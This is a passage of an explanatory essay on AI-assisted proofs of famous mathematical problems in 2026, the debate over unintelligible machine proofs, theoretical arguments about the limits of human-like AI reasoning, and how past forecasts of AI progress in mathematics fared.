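Gowers warned that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some limit N is a sum of three primes. Formally, N is a counterexample to the claim that there are exceptions above every limit. Yet nobody would describe the theorem that way, because Vinogradov had to prove something about every large odd number. Gowers suggests finding the first interesting variable in the statement and asking whether the mathematician has to find one such object or prove something about all of them.

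By that test, the results on zeta zeros and on VP and VNP are proofs, since each rules out every possible exception. They show that by late 2026 language models could do more than produce counterexamples. This is consistent with what Gowers said about the models of August, since he expected his observations to go out of date quickly and had noted that models could already prove some difficult statements.

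The type of statement may also be a poor guide to the type of work needed to prove it. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to produce a proof that a fluid flow can break down even with no outside force acting on it, which is a counterexample to the idea that such flows always stay smooth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution exists nearby. The first step is a search for an example, but the second is a long proof that has to cover everything that could go wrong with the approximate solution.

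Models may also solve whichever famous problems happen to suit them. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says this was a reasonable question about the earlier results. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Naming it in advance rules out choosing the test after seeing the result, but a single problem gives little evidence of how often models fail on others.

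### Must a proof be intelligible?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should do more than establish that a theorem is true. Traditionally, a proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and build on. They also don't have to take the result on trust, because in principle anyone can go through the argument. A proof of 17 million lines offers no such insight, and people who accept it have to trust machines. On this view, checking a formal proof cannot replace understanding an intelligible one.

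One reply is that an argument can have either validity or understanding without the other. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was full of ideas that experts could follow, but it had a gap. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles spent a year trying to fix it and almost gave up. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models had found problems in it within about eight hours. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is mathematics' consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

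Most mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups also have to trust others, because hardly anyone has read all 15,000 pages of its proof. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 GB of memory can recheck Alpöge's proof in minutes. They must trust the checker, but they can choose among several, and the same checker works for every theorem.

De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what mathematicians lose when no one understands a proof. In September, before either result on Navier–Stokes, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. The answer matters little for practical fluid dynamics, which already works well. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it.

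Whether such a loss lasts depends on how well people can explain the proof afterwards. They can sometimes do this quickly, as they did for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but Aaronson expects the work on the full hypothesis to take years. Tao ranks it as the least "digested" of the three results he discusses, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help. In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certify only that the proof is correct and look forward to work that will explain its new ideas. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the word "proof" should cover an argument that nobody yet understands, and it does not affect the evidence that the theorem is true.

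### Failures, steering and cost

A correct proof does not show how often the system failed on similar problems. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results by Quanta Magazine's count. The success rate would be about 75% if the model had tried 500 problems, but less than 1% if it had tried 50,000. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many it tried.

In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead improved a result about the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to vet its approaches. Anthropic calls the theorem an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. A reader of the finished paper alone would not learn about the failed ideas or the original goal.

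The amount of human guidance also varies widely. In the August attempt, people did little more than encourage Claude to "keep going". Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone. A single prompt limits how much people steer the model but not how much it computes, since one prompt could start a few minutes of work or weeks of work by many agents.

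Nobody seems to have published the cost of finding Alpöge's proof. Even checking a proof can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

By mid-November, three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release had been retracted, all because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Aaronson wrote on November 20 that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted. But a paper is retracted only if someone finds the mistake, and Buzzard cautions that nobody has yet run all the necessary checks on many of the papers, even those with Lean code. The number of papers with errors may therefore be higher than three.

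Researchers could estimate reliability better by choosing problems before any model attempts them and recording every failure. First Proof did this, but its ten problems are too few to give a precise success rate, and the models have improved since June.

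## What the limits imply for forecasts of human-like reasoning

A forecast that AI will "reason like people" may mean that AI systems will prove the theorems, make the plans and do the jobs that people can, or that they will reason by similar processes. Either could come true without the other. MAKER completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi by calling a small model for every move and counting votes, which no person would do. A program that exactly imitated an average person's thinking would fail most olympiad problems, as the average person would.

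The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it is to judge a process from its result. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge later said his figure of 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke and the real figure is 60,000. That is about 64 times the length of Masullo's draft, and no mathematician would write a proof that way. But little can be inferred from the length about how Claude found the ideas. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, makes Claude sound like a gifted colleague. The argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

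### From a theorem to a forecast

Theorems about limits concern results. To get from one of them to the forecast that AI will fall short of people, an argument needs something like these premises:

1. No system of a certain kind can solve every case of some problem with a given amount of time, memory or text.
2. Future AI systems will be of that kind and will have no more than those resources.
3. The cases they cannot solve include some that matter in practice.
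4. People can solve those cases.

If all four are true, future AI systems will not match people at something that matters. A theorem supplies only the first, and the best-known limits each lack at least one of the others:

| Limit | What is missing |
|---|---|
| One forward pass stays inside TC0 | Deployed models write intermediate text and can run programs |
| Planning is PSPACE-complete | People cannot solve the hardest cases either |
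| No program can decide which statements are provable | Nobody has shown that people can |
| No system is accurate, trusted and human-level at once | The hard cases contain the system itself, so they hardly ever arise in practice |
| Every model errs on infinitely many questions | Those questions may almost never come up |

Tools help only with limits specific to transformers. A model with a Python interpreter can track five cups through any number of swaps, but the combination is still a program, so the theorems about all programs still apply. For those theorems, the forecast depends on whether people do any better. The argument in *Hallucination Stations* fails at the first premise, and the compounding formula assumes that errors are never repaired.

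Mohsin and colleagues go from theorems to forecasts more directly. They describe results from computability and statistics as limits that "scale cannot surmount". This is literally true, because no larger model will solve the halting problem. They add that the limit matters in practice because users ask questions such as "Will this loop terminate?" But the halting theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Programmers answer that question about their own loops every day, often because the loop counts up to a fixed number, and a model can do the same. When a loop is hard to analyze, people get stuck too. For example, until November 2026, nobody knew whether a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would ever stop.

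Mohsin and colleagues also prove that the number of examples needed to learn unrelated facts, such as arbitrary dates, grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. People can't work out a stranger's birthday from general principles either, but both people and models can look it up.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Another approach is to argue that nobody could build a human-like system in the first place. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who tries to create human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions:

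- Human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do.
- Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw samples from the true distribution of human behavior. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors or irrelevant details.
- Any machine learning method is available at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The AI can be any type of program that Dr. Ingenia considers suitable, as long as that type includes at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines.

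The standard for success is low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A random guess lands in Bₛ with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the text needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if people might give 20 out of 1,000 possible replies, guessing succeeds 2% of the time. With a margin of 1/n² and situations 100 symbols long, the program has to succeed 2.01% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

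Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which theorists already knew to be hard. A solver receives random examples of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The solver has to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a method that worked, the solver could use it as follows:

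1. Treat each input as a situation and its label as the behavior, and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. If it clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect short program must exist, because the promise leaves no other possibility. If many repetitions never produce such a program, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable.

An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr. Ingenia's task "provably infeasible", though this depends on the unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, even for programs that make random choices. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They consider current systems "decoys" and argue that good performance today is no evidence against the theorem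 because it cannot scale up.

### Human behavior or any behavior

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's samples as examples of human behavior, but their proof allows samples from any distribution that a program can generate efficiently. A method that learns from human behavior might fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the solver could not use it. If the task instead requires a method that works on every such distribution, the proof is valid but shows only that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

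Human behavior is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that its output looks random. Programs can easily generate such random-looking data, but nobody has shown that human behavior resembles it in a way that would make the behavior impossible to learn.

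Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, though neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed value.

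A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behavior must contain parts that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the data include what they write down, learning may become far easier, much as Huang and colleagues' transformer learned the cup puzzle from written steps. Without those steps, the problem may no longer be interesting. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that is little evidence about whether a machine can learn to reason.

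Learning also depends on what a learner finds easy to learn, which researchers call its inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suits natural images. Children also pose a difficulty for the theorem. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's learning is a computation that produces human behavior from limited experience. This suggests that human behavior is learnable for a system with suitable biases. It does not guarantee that machine learning will work, because children start with biases that evolution gave them and learn by acting as well as watching.

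Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a problem at least as hard as the one in their proof, because the proof gives its hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, ideal conditions. Guerzhoy points out that the proof makes the task easier in some ways but may make it harder in another, by requiring success on arbitrary data. He does not claim to have proved that human-level reasoning can be learned from data, and nobody else has shown this.

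Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, for reasons that do not involve NP-hardness. In their view, human beings and the processes that produce intelligence are complex systems whose behavior no mathematical model can capture. Open-ended environments are also non-ergodic, which roughly means that even a long record of the past may not show how they usually behave. The argument applies more to copying human thinking than to matching its results, since a system can prove a theorem without containing a model of a mathematician. People also have only imperfect models of the world, so the argument needs a reason why machines would require better ones.

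Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores because test questions leak into training data, many tests are badly built, and developers optimize for the tests. These are fair objections to many benchmarks, but they do not apply to a proof of an open problem, because an open problem has no known answer that could leak.

### Same questions, similar effort

One way to compare the reasoning processes of people and models is to give both the same questions and see whether the same ones take the most effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports such a test for abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation for some facts. The researchers measured people's effort by response time and the models' effort by the number of reasoning tokens. Longer questions took people longer (the correlation was 0.67),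 but after statistically controlling for length, questions that took people more time still tended to take the models more tokens. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Counting only correct answers made no significant difference.

Developers can also set how much a model reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing this setting did not change how closely the models' effort matched people's. The experiment covered only two models, both from the GPT-OSS family, and the paper describes token counts as a coarse measure of a model's computation.

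Researchers disagree about what such correlations mean. Andrea de Varda and colleagues started a published exchange by claiming, in a paper's title, that the cost of thinking is similar in people and large reasoning models. One reply was that the comparison offered "no deep insights". De Varda and colleagues answered that a model's written reasoning can help explain the cost of human thinking even if it doesn't faithfully record how the model got its answer.

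Similar effort is weak evidence of a similar process, because some problems require more work from almost any solver. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 25 single-digit multiplications, while multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers takes four. A person and a simple calculator program would both take longer on the larger problem.

Errors can be more revealing than correct answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. People are more likely to accept a bad argument, such as "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", if they believe its conclusion. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models had the same bias. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human mistakes without sharing the process that causes them.

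Other errors look less human. Also in 2024, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the model was relying partly on what text usually looks like. In Kambhampati and colleagues' maze experiments, small models could find correct paths after writing invalid search records, which points to another difference from human reasoning. But psychologists have found since the 1970s that people, too, often give inaccurate reasons for their own choices.

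*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of published studies, calls it controversial whether language models use a human-like reasoning procedure and does not try to settle the matter. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute calls a chain of thought "a trick" and says it is "still just next‑token prediction". Next-token prediction describes how a model produces text but leaves open what the model computes along the way. Writing out steps also adds computational power.

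### Beyond problems with checkable answers

Current disagreement is mostly about results, particularly whether success in mathematics will spread to other work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will generalize. As far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it without several months of guidance from Alpöge. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and answers there are much harder to check. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he says "didn't generalize to all that much else".

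He is right about the guidance in this case, but most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so not every open problem needs an expert collaborator. Many of those papers also included no Lean code, although formal checking may still have helped train the model. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster made the same comparison after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but according to Scientific American he meant it as a sign of a major change.

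Some people who expect rapid progress support Marcus's point about checking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked frontier agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results. One possible explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark each attempt. The gap need not be permanent. Developers could train models to write reports or business plans using marks from a model grader, as they did for QED-Nano's proofs, although the grader's mistakes would be harder to find than in a proof.

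Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey of reasoning failures, told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". Song thinks human-level reasoning may require new architectures, better models of the world, training for robustness, and closer links with structured reasoning and physical interaction. He also considers neural networks "clearly part of the AGI picture". His claim about scaling is modest, and developers have not relied on scale alone. Reasoning models improved greatly because of a change in training, and many systems now use external tools.

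In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of the forecasters predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Such systems could work on any remaining weaknesses, including on open-ended tasks.

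Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times. But METR would not be surprised by a total anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI alone would have sped up progress only about 1.2 times. Models can also speed up human researchers by writing code and running experiments without being able to replace them, which would require choosing what to study, something the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' test did badly.

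Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He and Marcus thus agree that testing matters but differ on how much of the world's important work people can test. AI research is only partly testable, since researchers can measure whether a new training method raises scores but need judgment to decide whether the scores measure the right thing.

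### The forecasters' record

Most dated forecasts about AI and mathematics were too cautious. Several concern the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and a question about the Navier–Stokes equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000.

| Forecast | When made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | December 2024 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026 |
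| A Millennium problem falls within "a year or year and a half" (Google DeepMind's chief executive) | January 2025 | That period ended in July 2026, two months before OpenAI's result |
| A 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030 that AI solves or substantially helps to solve one (median expert) | August–September 2025 | It happened about a year later |
| The Riemann hypothesis falls around 2035 (the forecasting site Metaculus) | November 2026 | Alpöge released the proof within days |

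The figure for 2054 comes from Todd's review of such forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). DeepMind's forecast was too optimistic, though only by about two months if success by any company counts. Todd finds that such optimism was typical of AI company leaders, whose predictions for the next six months usually took six to 18 months to come true. He also gives an example of the opposite mistake. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted progress of this kind in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was more accurate in 2024, when he predicted that methods with verifiable results would help mathematics more than other fields.

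The 10% and 20% estimates come from *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Some of the skeptics on the panel reasoned from supposed limits of language models, writing that such a problem would require "entirely new architectures" or more creativity than pattern matching allows. Others cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Their low numbers may partly reflect that delay, which would make them less wrong than they look. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users rarely update their predictions, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than the site's forecast of 2035.

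Judgments about current ability also became outdated quickly. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The Riemann proof three months later is only partial evidence against this, because an experienced mathematician guided the work. OpenAI's October results are stronger evidence, since most of them needed little guidance. In planning, Kambhampati's retrieval account implied a sharp drop in performance on disguised tasks, but by 2026 the drop had shrunk to 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

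Forecasters can overcorrect as well. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the estimated chance on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Good results in mathematics had not yet changed most people's work, and Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

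The broadest of these forecasts concerns that work. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
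- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this milestone would be reached before 2100. Assuming that it is, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047. News reports often leave out the assumption that the milestone will be reached before 2100. Someone who held the median expert's views on both questions would put the chance of reaching it by 2050 at 40%.

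The definition doesn't specify how the system must reason, so a system could meet both conditions by methods no person would use. The definition does cover much work whose quality is hard to check, where Marcus expects AI to lag, as do Kapoor and colleagues. That could justify a date far later than the mathematical results alone would suggest. But the panel also forecast progress that was too slow on a test of longer tasks. METR measures the length, in hours of expert work, of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey closed three days later, on May 11, shortly before the first of the year's famous mathematical results.
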